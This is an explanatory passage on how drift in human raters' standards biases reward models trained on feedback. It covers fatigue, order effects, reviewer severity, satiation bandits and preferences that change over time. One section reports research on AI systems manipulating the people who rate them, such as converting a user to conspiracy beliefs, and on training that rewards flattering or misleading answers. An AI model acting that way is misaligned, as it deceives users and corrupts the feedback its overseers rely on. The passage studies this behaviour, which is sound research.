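The audit found 44 cases in which a person gave clearly different scores to an identical exchange. The researchers first searched for very similar exchanges scored by the same person, which gave 683 pairs. They kept the 136 pairs whose scores differed by at least 15 points, then selected the 44 in which the prompt, the reply and the chatbot were all the same. The scores in these cases differed by 35 points on average, but that average excludes identical exchanges whose scores differed by less than 15 points. The 44 cases therefore show that large contradictions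 happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

These cases also don't show a trend, because the researchers selected them by the size of the difference and ignored its direction. Suppose a rater never drifts, but each score contains random noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. Two scores for the same reply will differ by 15 points or more about 29% of the time. A search for large differences would find plenty of cases, with rises and falls equally likely. To test for drift, a researcher would have to keep every pair of scores for the same reply, including pairs with similar scores, and average the later score minus the earlier one.

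Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by likely cause. In 25, they judged that the exchange gave people nothing to have a stable opinion about, as with the greeting. In another 14, people could reasonably judge the reply in more than one way. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, an answer that might seem balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like mistakes, such as careless reading, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. This classification is plausible, but it is based on the content of the exchanges, so it can't rule out that a person had grown tired of greetings.

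The audit also covered PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings in which nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared prompts with similar meanings. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. This is evidence that wording affects ratings, but it doesn't show that ratings change with repetition.

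In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher scores may come from the scale itself, since a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Even so, developers who discard inconsistent raters to reduce noise could be left with a harsher group.

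### Eighty hidden repeats

Researchers can avoid this selection problem by planning the repeats in advance. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied how often the phrase "rather than" irritates readers of scientific papers. Two of the researchers each labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase as annoying, legitimate or unsure. They worked in two batches on different days. In each batch, 40 early items came back later under new identifiers, which gave 80 hidden repeats per person.

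| | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Same label both times | 61 of 80 (76%) | 67 of 80 (84%) |
| Changed to "annoying" | 3 | 2 |
| Changed from "annoying" | 4 | 0 |
| 2026 uses labelled annoying, first batch | 11.5% | 5.6% |
| 2026 uses labelled annoying, second batch | 11.6% | 10.0% |

The repeated items show no clear drift in either annotator. Yet the second annotator found almost twice as large a share of the 2026 uses annoying in the second batch as in the first. The repeats couldn't have detected this jump, because items were repeated only within their own batch, and the second annotator's rate was flat within each batch. There were also too few repeats, since a rise of 4.4 percentage points in the share of annoying items would change only three or four labels in 80.

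The jump may still be partly due to chance. The two batches contained different sentences, and the trend over all of the second annotator's labels was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Both annotators had also analysed the first batch before labelling the second, so they may have known better what to look for.

The first annotator reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase, although their labels were steady across the two batches. In a separate set that both labelled later, the first annotator found 17.9% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying, while the second found only 5.0% annoying. Zamaraeva and colleagues think growing sensitisation may explain the first annotator's increase. If so, it didn't affect both people. A developer who wants to detect changes over weeks should repeat old items in later batches, and expect to need hundreds of repeats if the label is rare.

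### Position in the sequence

Most annotation projects include no repeated items. But if the items are in random order, a trend in the labels must come from the raters.

Researchers have found such a trend in hate speech labelling. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment in which 917 people labelled tweets in late 2022 as hate speech, offensive language or neither, each using one of five screen designs that asked for the labels in different ways. According to an abstract for Destatis' *Conference on Foundations and Advances of Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024), the researchers grouped the tweets at random into ordered batches of 50, and each person labelled one batch. In all five designs, people were less likely to label a tweet as hateful or offensive when it came later in the batch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) likewise found that annotators' judgements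 changed with the order of the items.

Either habituation to offensive language or fatigue would explain this decline. A wish to save clicks is a weaker explanation, because one of the designs showed all three answers on a single screen, where "neither" was probably no quicker to choose. The decline occurred even though annotators had read clear definitions in a tutorial and could reread them at any time. No such decline appeared in the research-proposal experiment when the mix stayed constant, so the effect isn't universal.

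The items just before a text can also affect its rating. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator who was scoring texts for a second time reported feeling more sensitive to objectivity after several highly subjective texts in a row, and tending to score the next texts as less subjective. Adaptation-level theory predicts this contrast, although this is only one person's impression. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, so such effects may explain some of the disagreement between them.

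### Runs of identical labels

When a project records when each label was made, researchers can also look for signs of inattention. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues did this for 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of Botswana and South Africa, in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026). Three students labelled every tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear, in a short training round and seven batches of 500.

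The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training round to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was steady for two students and weaker for the third. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that those two had begun to label without close attention.

It helps to know how long the runs would be if nobody copied their previous label. In the final dataset, about 15% of the tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. If labels with these shares arrive in random order, the chance that two in a row match is 0.15² + 0.42² + 0.43², or about 38%. The average run is then

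1 / (1 − 0.38) = 1.6

With the same label shares, a student who copied the previous label 15% of the time would have an average run of 1.9. But if the shares changed to 60%, 30% and 10%, the average run would be 1.85 without any copying. A long average run is therefore a reason to look more closely at a rater, but it doesn't prove carelessness.

Other evidence does suggest that the labelling changed. Agreement between the three students fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed mostly about whether a tweet was negative or neutral. Tweet length made little difference to agreement, so longer tweets in the later batches probably don't explain the drop.

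Speed doesn't explain the fall in agreement. The typical time between labels dropped from about 20 seconds in the training round to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but the students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement dropped most sharply, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and fifth batches, after their speed had levelled off. A developer who looked only for unusually fast answers would have missed this drop.

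Abdulmumin and colleagues found that agreement depended much more on how close together in time the students labelled the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first and last labels. Drift would produce this pattern if each student's standard moved differently, because labels made weeks apart would come from different standards.

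There are other explanations, though. The students finished the early batches at about the same time, but the labels for a tweet in the seventh batch were more than 20 days apart on average, so the effect of the time gap is hard to separate from the effect of being late in the project. The fifth batch also coincided with coursework deadlines and tests. The students may also have sometimes sat together and discussed the tweets, because they agreed almost perfectly when they labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, even though the labelling tool hid their labels from each other.

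### Accuracy within a session

Falling accuracy is easier to interpret than falling scores, because each item has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the rater. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) looks for falling accuracy in CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 people each sorted 200 small images into ten categories, such as cats, trucks and ships. Average accuracy was 94.9%. The paper compares each person's accuracy on the first 100 images and the last 100.

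Of the 2,571 people, 18 (0.7%) became less accurate by more than 10 percentage points. If everyone had the average accuracy throughout, chance would produce a fall that large in only about one person. Less accurate people vary more, so chance probably explains some of the 18, but not all. Harder images were not the cause, because other annotators were accurate on the same images.

Nine of the 18 had passed the attention checks that the dataset's creators used to screen people. The checks were ten extra images spread through the session, so a lapse lasting 20 images might affect only one of them, or none. A person could get two wrong and still pass.

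The individual records show why a single correction for time would work badly:

- One person was almost perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply.
- Another fell to about 15% accuracy around images 100 to 120, then recovered completely.
- A third improved at the start, stayed near perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered.

Mou and colleagues counted only annotators who got worse. If just as many had improved by 10 points, the data would suggest erratic attention rather than fatigue. Most annotators showed no large decline, so these records are better evidence that a few people can change a lot than that everyone gradually tires.

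Larger changes can occur among experts. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms at workshops and correctly cleared 82.7% of the healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. In another study, senior doctors corrected more than 117,000 draft reports by trainee radiologists. The drafts and final versions became less similar over the working day. Similarity partly recovered around midday, but less so towards the end of the week. That pattern fits fatigue, but similarity does not directly measure accuracy. Harder cases later in the day, or changes in how the senior doctors edited, could also have contributed.

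### A large project without visible drift

Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*, found no such decline. They asked 37 people to follow written directions through photographs of building interiors. The participants made 11,886 attempts, or about 320 each. Some of the directions came from people, some came from computer programs, and some contained errors that the researchers had deliberately introduced.

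They divided each person's results by that person's average so that differences in ability wouldn't obscure a trend, then averaged over blocks of 50 attempts. The combined results stayed flat. People also didn't get noticeably better at coping with the faulty directions, although that estimate is less precise because there were fewer such attempts.

This result is good evidence that people can do hundreds of similar tasks without a general change in performance. It is weaker evidence about ratings, because the analysis over time tracked how well people followed the route, not the scores from 1 to 5 they gave the directions after each attempt. Someone could have kept finding the way while becoming less patient with bad directions. The flat average could also hide a few people who improved and a few who got worse.

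### When a new reviewer joins

Projects that run for months often change raters, which can look like a change in the agent. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an AI agent that conducts live job interviews by voice and video. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, roughly two weeks apart. Their checklist covered nine areas, including slow responses, interruptions and frozen video. The main measure was an index based on the share of checks that an interview passed.

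Reviewer A scored part of every batch and worked alone until 21 May, when Reviewer B joined and began scoring about half of each batch. A third reviewer scored part of a single batch. B was much stricter than A, scoring recordings from the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower on average. As a result, the raw average rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month over the whole period. After Zhang and Esposito adjusted for the reviewers, the trend was 0.102 standard deviations a month, and the index rose by 0.53 in all.

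The adjustment works because A and B scored interviews from the same batches. In the notation used earlier, a reviewer's average for a batch is

average score = q(t) + s

where q(t) is the quality of the agent at the time of the batch and s is the reviewer's stable leaning. Suppose A gives an average of 7 in April. In June, A gives 7.5 and B gives 6.5, and each scores half of the recordings. The overall average is still 7. But both reviewers scored the same agent in June, so the one-point gap between them must come from the reviewers. A's average has gone up by half a point since April, and if A's standard hasn't changed, this is how much the agent has improved.

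If B had replaced A completely, the average would have dropped from 7 to 6.5, and no one could tell from the scores alone whether the agent had become worse or the new reviewer was stricter.

The real figures follow the same pattern. Between 9 May and 10 August, the adjusted index rose by 0.48 standard deviations, but the raw average rose by only 0.13. B scored 112 of the 260 recordings in the 10 August batch, or 43%. Multiplying this share by B's severity of −0.79 gives −0.34, which accounts for the 0.35 difference apart from rounding.

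A researcher can compare all the reviewers as long as chains of shared batches connect them, even if some pairs have no batch in common. If A and B share one batch, and B and C share another, the researcher can compare A with C by adding the gap between A and B to the gap between B and C, although the errors in the two estimates also add up.

The method also requires that neither reviewer gets the harder recordings and that each reviewer's severity stays constant. Zhang and Esposito could partly test the second condition by measuring the gap between A and B in each of the nine batches that A and B shared. B was stricter every time, but the gap varied from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, more than chance would explain (p = 0.015). At least one reviewer's severity must therefore have changed, but the gap can't show whose. The gap had no steady trend, so the estimate of the agent's improvement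 over several months is more reliable than the estimate for any single batch. The estimated improvement was also similar, at 0.124 a month, when the researchers used only A's scores without adjustment.

A single severity figure for each reviewer can still mislead. B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A about slow responses but only 0.13 stricter about the structure of the conversation, and they largely agreed about frozen video. Although B was stricter on the index, B was more lenient about the worst faults and reported fewer critical failures than A. Zhang and Esposito observe that the reviewers differed most on questions of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and least on whether an event had happened. A company that applied one correction to all of B's scores could fix the wrong part of its agent.

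### Drift that all reviewers share

Overlap reveals differences between reviewers, so it can't reveal a change that they have in common. Let d(t) be a shift in standards that A and B share. Their average scores for a batch are

A's average = q(t) + d(t) + s(A)

B's average = q(t) + d(t) + s(B)

Subtracting one from the other removes both q(t) and d(t), so the gap between the reviewers is the same however far their shared standard has moved. Following either reviewer over time gives the change in q(t) + d(t), with no way to divide it between the agent and the reviewers. Each of these histories would produce the improvement that Zhang and Esposito measured:

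| Change in the agent | Change in both reviewers | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| +0.53 | 0 | +0.53 |
| 0 | 0.53 more lenient | +0.53 |
| +1.00 | 0.47 stricter | +0.53 |

Zhang and Esposito acknowledge this problem and assume that the reviewers' shared standard stayed constant. They consider this plausible because, apart from the additions, neither the checklist nor the reviewers changed. But practice and rising expectations can shift people's judgements even when the instructions stay the same, and both reviewers watched the same agent improve.

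Evidence from outside the reviews makes a real improvement more likely. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems. These tickets came from job candidates, who hadn't scored hundreds of recordings, so drift in the reviewers can't explain the fall. A change in the mix of candidates might explain it, because fewer came through referrals over the summer, and referred candidates may be more or less likely to complain than others.

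The improvement was also concentrated in areas that the engineers had worked on. The share of interviews that lost marks for conversation structure fell from 63% to 23%, but interruptions, pacing, coherence and frozen video showed no clear trend. If the reviewers had become more lenient about everything, scores should have risen in those areas too. However, most areas already received full marks in more than 90% of recordings, so their scores had little room to rise.

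The reviewers also rated their overall impression of each interview from 1 to 10, and these ratings are harder to interpret than the checklist results. They showed no significant trend after adjustment for the reviewers. The reviewers may have come to expect more from the agent, which would hold down an overall rating more than a count of specific faults. Or the ratings may have depended on things that the checklist left out and that didn't improve.

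Scoring some of the March recordings again in August would have provided a direct test of whether the reviewers' shared standard had moved.

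## What drifting ratings do to the learned reward

The usual training methods don't account for when a rater gave each score. If raters' standards change during a project, the reward model learns part of that change. How much it learns depends on which behaviours raters saw early and which they saw late.

### How a change over time becomes a wrong ranking

In the simplest kind of drift, raters shift their scores for every behaviour by the same amount, d(t), at time t. Regression learns the mean score for each behaviour x, so with enough scores the learned reward is

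r(x) = q(x) + D(x)

where q(x) is the true quality and D(x) is the average of d(t) over the times when people rated x. The learned difference between two behaviours, A and B, is therefore

r(B) − r(A) = q(B) − q(A) + D(B) − D(A)

If the behaviours were rated in random order, D(A) and D(B) would be nearly equal, but an agent in training does A for a while before it learns to do B. When a score is given therefore depends on the behaviour, so the drift biases the learned reward in one direction.

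If scores fall by 0.2 per session, a behaviour worth 5 gets 5 in session 1, but a better one worth 6 gets only 4.2 in session 10, after nine drops totalling 1.8 points. The reward model then ranks the better behaviour below the worse one.

The error is smaller if the two behaviours overlap in time:

| When raters see the behaviours | Learned reward, early behaviour (worth 5) | Learned reward, later behaviour (worth 6) |
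|---|---|---|
| Early one in session 1, later one in session 10 | 5.00 | 4.20 |
| Early one in sessions 1 to 5, later one in sessions 6 to 10 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| Later one grows steadily from 10% of session 1 to all of session 10 | 4.47 | 4.80 |
| Both equally common in every session | 4.10 | 5.10 |

Only the last arrangement recovers the true one-point difference. Because ratings fall by 0.2 points per session, the later behaviour loses its whole advantage once raters see it, on average, five sessions after the other (5 × 0.2 = 1).

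Drift toward leniency is harder to notice because the rising scores look like progress. If raters become more lenient by 0.2 per session, a later behaviour worth only 4 gets 5.8 in session 10 and outranks the better, earlier one. Training then rewards the worse behaviour.

The error can also spread to behaviour that nobody has rated. A neural reward model predicts scores from the features of an answer, and it can pick up any feature that changed at the same time as the raters. Suppose a chatbot's answers grow by 20 words per session while their quality stays the same, and scores fall by 0.2 points per session. A straight line fitted to score against length then slopes down by 0.01 points per word. A model that learns this slope will take a point off any answer for every extra 100 words. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and the omitted variable here is time.

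Developers often test a reward model on ratings held out of training. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, this test can't reveal a bias that the held-out ratings share. In the first row of the table, a model that predicts 5 and 4.2 would match the held-out scores perfectly.

An agent that keeps collecting ratings may partly correct itself. For example, an agent might try the early behaviour in session 1 and the later one in session 2, then always pick whichever has the higher average rating. The later behaviour starts at 5.8, but its average drops by 0.1 per session. After session 11 it reaches 4.9, below the 5 that the early behaviour got in session 1, so the agent switches back. Raters now give the early behaviour 2.8, its average falls to 3.9, and the agent returns to the later, better behaviour. The mistake lasts only one session because people rate the old behaviour again under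 the new standard, which doesn't happen when an agent is trained on a fixed dataset.

Sometimes the agent's own improvement causes the drift. In the virtual dog experiment, people seemed to score a step partly by comparing it with what the dog usually did. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes any signal that depends on the learner's current competence as closer to an advantage than to a stationary reward. For example, a step worth 5 gets a score of +3 when the agent averages 2, while a step worth 6 gets a score of 0 when the agent averages 6. A regression on these scores ranks the worse step higher. COACH, which treats feedback as an advantage, can use the same scores correctly.

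### Which changes cancel in a comparison

Comparing two behaviours in the same session removes drift that affects both ratings equally. By session 10 both ratings have fallen by 1.8 points, so the gap between them is still one point.

The shift doesn't cancel if repetition has affected one behaviour more than the other. Let h(A) and h(B) be the effects of earlier exposure on the rater's experience of each. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives

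P(rater prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(q(B) − q(A) + h(B) − h(A))))

Suppose the rater has just watched the better behaviour nine times and enjoyed it 0.2 points less each time, while the worse one still feels fresh. The better behaviour's score has fallen from 6 to 4.2, which is 0.8 below the worse one's 5, so the rater picks the better behaviour only 31% of the time.

Small advantages for novelty can also add up when a developer compares each version of an agent only with the one before it. If ten updates make no real difference, but each new version seems 0.2 points better because it is less familiar, raters will pick the newer version 55% of the time in every round. A reward model fitted to these comparisons will score the last version 2 points above the original and predict that people would prefer it 88% of the time. If raters compared those two versions directly, and both were equally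 familiar, they would pick each half the time.

A shrinking scale causes a different error. Suppose a rater uses the full range at first, then starts moving every score halfway towards 5. Behaviours worth 7 and 9 initially get those scores, and later get 6 and 7. Their order is the same, but the gap is half as large. The order is reliable only within a session, because a behaviour worth 8 that gets 6.5 late in the project will rank below one worth 7 that got 7 at the start.

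In comparisons, the equivalent change is that choices depend less on quality:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

The rationality parameter, β, sets how closely a rater's choices follow the hidden rewards. If β falls from 1 to 0.5, a rater picks an answer that is 2 points better 73% of the time instead of 88%. A model that assumes β is still 1 will infer a gap of only 1 point. Some models allow each rater a different β, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) points out that this describes a rater with one number that is fixed across all contexts. Such a model therefore can't represent a rater who becomes less discerning during the day.

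Smaller gaps between ratings matter when an agent has to trade one quality against another. Suppose raters judge politeness in the first week, when β is 1, and accuracy in the fourth, when β is 0.5. The true value of politeness is 2 points and that of accuracy is 3. The reward model learns 2 for politeness and 1.5 for accuracy, so it scores a polite answer with a mistake above a blunt answer without one, even though the average ratings favor the better answer in every pair it trained on.

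| Change in the rater | Scores from different sessions | Comparisons within a session |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter about everything | Later behaviour looks worse | Cancels |
| Tired of one behaviour | That behaviour looks worse | Favours the less familiar behaviour |
| Uses less of the scale | Good later behaviour looks worse, and bad later behaviour looks better | Keeps the order but shrinks the gap |
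| Changes beliefs or priorities | Can change the order | Can change the order |

### A model of raters in different states

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's model covers the last row of the table. In it, the reward a person attaches to an answer depends on their state while working, such as calm or strain. The training data mix judgements from different states, and the reward model fits the average probability of each choice.

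That average may not match any rater's preference. Suppose strained raters prefer a comforting answer to a practical one by 2 points, while calm raters prefer the practical answer by 1 point. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, strained raters choose the comforting answer 88% of the time and calm raters choose it 27% of the time. If half the judgements come from each state, the average is 57%, which the formula converts to a gap of 0.3 points in favour of comfort. This differs from both groups' preferences and from the average of their two gaps, which is 0.5 points.

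In a simpler version, p₀ is the probability that an unaffected rater prefers a certain answer, δ is the change in this probability under strain, and f is the fraction of judgements that strain affects. The average is then

p = p₀ + f × δ

If strain affects 20% of judgements and raises the probability of choosing one option by 15 percentage points in those judgements, a 50% preference for that option becomes 53%. The learned reward gap between the two options then goes from 0 to ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. Collecting more judgements won't remove this change, just as it won't remove a shared shift in scores.

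Training can enlarge this small difference. Let λ be the strength of the penalty that keeps the new policy close to the old one. If training reaches the ideal policy, which it may not in practice, the shift multiplies the odds of producing the favoured answer instead of the other by e^(0.12/λ). This factor is 1.13 when λ is 1 and 3.3 when λ is 0.1.

When raters work under the same conditions, their states may also be correlated. This makes the average shift harder to detect, though no larger. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, and provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. If each makes one judgement, the standard error of a 50% preference rises from 1.6 to 7.2 percentage points, which would easily hide a shift of 3 points.

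These values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the model as a hypothesis. The evidence they cite on psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see violent or abusive material. There is much less evidence about people who compare chatbot answers.

One prediction is that strained raters will favour answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, offer unconditional validation and delay practical advice. Models trained on these judgements should show the same pattern when users write about distress or loneliness, but not when they ask factual questions. A general effort to make a model warmer should affect both kinds of conversation more evenly.

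The proposed audit uses 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety questions. Each model answers every prompt at least five times. Researchers then measure features such as how early the first validating sentence appears and the ratio of sentences that validate the user to sentences that redirect them towards advice or help.

A planned pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, a publicly available language model. It would test only whether the measures are reliable and can distinguish the stages. It couldn't show that human raters caused any difference, partly because GPT-4o supplied some of the training answers and preference ratings.

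The full audit would also have trouble identifying the cause, since a company may deliberately train its model to comfort grieving users. A more direct test would check whether individual raters come to prefer validating answers as they see more distressing material. That requires records that outside researchers don't have. The test must also separate the effect of exposure from that of changes in the tasks, since a rater who sees more distressing prompts may choose more comforting answers because those prompts call for them.

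### When people really do like something less

If a listener has really tired of a song, the lower score is accurate, and a music service should play something else. Deciding when to play the song again is harder.

Researchers study such choices as bandit problems, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. An agent repeatedly chooses among several options and sees the reward only for the one it picked. In the standard version, each option's average reward is fixed, so the agent should find the best option and keep choosing it. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, instead let the reward fall with use and recover with rest:

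new satiation = carry-over × (old satiation + 1 if the agent chose the option)

reward = fresh value − sensitivity × satiation

Carry-over, between 0 and 1, is the share of satiation that lasts until the next turn. Sensitivity is how much satiation reduces enjoyment.

Suppose carry-over is 0.5, sensitivity is 2, and two songs have fresh values of 8 and 7. If the service plays only the first song, the listener's enjoyment goes 8, 7, 6.5, 6.25, falling towards 6. If it alternates, enjoyment of each song partly recovers while the other plays, and settles at 7.33 for the first song and 6.33 for the second. The average is 6.83, which is higher than the long-run 6 from repeating the better song.

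In the long run, this happens whenever

difference in fresh value < 2 × sensitivity × carry-over / (1 − carry-over²)

With these numbers the limit is 2.67 points. The table shows the long-run average enjoyment for second songs of different quality.

| Fresh value of second song | Always the first | Alternate | First, first, second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.00 | 6.83 | 6.81 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 6.33 | 6.48 |
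| 5 | 6.00 | 5.83 | 6.14 |
| 4 | 6.00 | 5.33 | 5.81 |

A second song worth 5 is too weak to play every other time but still useful as an occasional break. An agent that assumes fixed rewards could miss the value of such breaks. If it tested each song in one long run, it would record about 6 for a song worth 8 and 5 for a song worth 7, and would then play the first song forever.

Choosing whatever the listener would enjoy most right now is a better rule, but it isn't always optimal. Liu and colleagues prove that it is optimal when all the options have the same fresh value, carry-over and sensitivity, and that the rule then cycles through them. When the options differ, letting the best one rest can give a higher total. Suppose there is time for three songs, sensitivity is 1, carry-over is 0.5, and the fresh values are 5.75 and 5. The rule plays the better song twice, which gives 5.75 and 5.25,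 and either song then gives 5, for a total of 16. Playing the weaker song between two plays of the better one gives 5.75, 5 and 5.5, for a total of 16.25.

Li, Mintz and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to health apps in *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*. People may start to ignore reminders to exercise if they get too many, then respond again after a break. The model separates a reminder's lasting effect from the person's temporary state. This works only if the temporary state changes over time, since someone whose response was always dulled would look the same as someone who got a weak reminder.

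Li and colleagues measure their method by its regret, the reward it loses compared with an agent that knows everything about the person. They prove that total regret grows no faster than roughly the number of decisions to the power of 3/4, so the upper limit on average regret per decision halves when there are 16 times as many decisions. The method also had lower regret than existing methods on data from two health trials. But it assumes the designer already knows the general form of habituation and recovery.

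Variety can reduce enjoyment. Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman (1999), in *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety*, found that people switched away from a favourite even when they would have enjoyed repeating it more. In the song example, switching would reduce enjoyment if satiation faded quickly. With a carry-over of 0.1, repeating the better song gives an average of 7.78, and alternating it with the song worth 7 gives 7.48.

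Yet when Ratner and colleagues asked for an overall evaluation afterwards, people favoured the varied sequences. So even if both sets of ratings are honest, an agent trained on ratings of each song might repeat the favourite, while one trained on ratings of the whole session would mix in others.

### When the agent changes the person

Repeated exposure can also change someone's tastes. In Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, a list of numbers represents the user's tastes and another represents each item, and the closer the match, the higher the rating tends to be. To model mere exposure, they move the user's tastes a fixed fraction of the way towards each item the system recommends:

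new taste = old taste + γ × (item − old taste)

Suppose a user starts with a taste of 1 for music and 0 for sport, and γ is 0.1. After ten recommendations of pure sport, the taste for sport has risen to 0.65 and the taste for music has fallen to 0.35.

Curmei and colleagues also model hedonic adaptation, in which tastes drift back to a personal baseline whatever the system recommends. In a third model, tastes move towards items that are better than expected and away from disappointing ones. Simulated users in this model became keen on a repeated item, stopped finding it surprising, then lost all interest in it. The researchers found no evidence of such swings in the psychological literature, so the model's formula may be wrong. They didn't test any of the models on data from a real recommendation system.

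These models show how an agent could earn better ratings by changing the person who gives them. Curmei and colleagues simulated a recommender that offered only items in the direction the user's tastes had just moved, which pushed those tastes further. When the simulated users were subject to the mere-exposure effect, it did better than a standard recommender on both average rating and variety. A developer who looked only at those two measures would choose it without knowing that it had changed users' tastes.

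In the first example of drift, scores fell by 0.2 per session whatever the agent did. But if the agent's behaviour affects the drift, training for high scores also rewards anything that makes the rater more generous. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this by adding the person's cognitive state, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, to the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning. The agent's actions can alter this state, so the same action can have different rewards before and after the person changes.

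In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates the first one −100, but seeing it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one +100. Over ten steps his ratings total −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, so an agent that maximises the sum of his ratings, each taken at the time he gives it, will convert him.

Training the agent on Bob's initial judgement would prevent this only if he starts out as a sceptic. If he starts as a believer, the agent will keep showing him conspiracy theories and draw him back whenever he begins to doubt them. Serving the initial judgement can also make a person unhappy. In another example, Derek's ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life, so an agent that helps him become one will leave him wishing he weren't.

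Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for an agent and find that each either risks unwanted influence or can make the agent too cautious to be useful.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Initial | The person at the start | Can lock in early views |
| Final | The person at the end | Ignores earlier objections to being changed |
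| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the agent | Gives up on helping people improve their judgement beyond that |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, if the agent leaves their development unchanged | May allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic | The person now, without planning ahead | Still allows quick influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged | One standard that someone has chosen | Someone has to decide which standard is correct |
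| Unambiguously desirable | Every version of the person, who must all find the agent at least as good as inaction | May allow only inaction |

They place TAMER, which learns from live feedback, closest to the real-time objective. Standard training of language models is closer to the final objective, because people judge an answer after reading it. This training rewards answers that flatter or mislead people into giving higher ratings. The examples are deliberately simple, so they prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would in practice.

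### Whether to serve the earlier or the later preference

Earlier and later preferences don't always conflict. Someone who is tired of a song and someone who has just discovered it might both accept a plan to play it every other day. But Bob's two selves can't agree on a plan, because one never wants to see conspiracy theories and the other always does.

When earlier and later preferences conflict, several recent works favour the later one. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of personal assistants, simulates users whose tastes change after events in their lives. It marks an answer correct if it fits the new taste and wrong if it fits the old one. In the model from *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), people are worse off the more strongly an AI system holds to their past preferences, though frequent updates can offset some of the harm. The paper also warns that such a system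 could keep people from experiences that would change their values for the better.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves a related result about a user whose preference between two actions switches once, at a random point in 1,000 rounds. An agent that ignores feedback has to guess when the switch happens, and the best guess, halfway through, gives about 250 wrong actions on average. An agent that updates after its first mistake makes only one. But the proof assumes that feedback reveals the right action. If a low score comes from a tired rater whose preference hasn't changed, the agent that updates will abandon the right action.

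There are also good reasons to respect earlier preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food. Obeying the later request defeats the purpose of the first. The case for the later preference is even weaker if the assistant helped create it, for example by soothing Alice's worries about her health because this made her more satisfied.

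Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that developers should stop treating preferences as a fixed target and pay attention to how AI systems change them. They distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values. On this view, Alice's craving and her earlier instruction are different kinds of preference, so the newer one doesn't automatically replace the older. Kanwal and Tran want preferences to change only in ways that people endorse on reflection and that don't result from manipulation. This is a reasonable standard, but a rating alone can't show whether a change meets it.

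A compromise is to count both. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) treats such decisions as a matter of combining the values of a person's past, present and future selves. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* explains the reasoning with the example of becoming a parent, which may change what a person values. Future selves deserve some weight because they will live with the decision, and past selves may deserve some because they made sacrifices that led to it.

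Which style the learned reward favours can depend entirely on how earlier and later ratings are weighted. Suppose a user first gives a chatty style 8 and a brief style 6, and a month later gives them 5 and 7. With equal weights, both styles average 6.5. The chatty style comes out ahead if the earlier ratings count for more, and the brief style does if the later ones do.

Rating drift can also change the result. If the user's later scores move halfway towards 6, they become 5.5 and 6.5. The chatty style then averages 6.75 and the brief style 6.25. The user's later preferences now have less influence on the averages, only because the user expresses them with a narrower range of scores.

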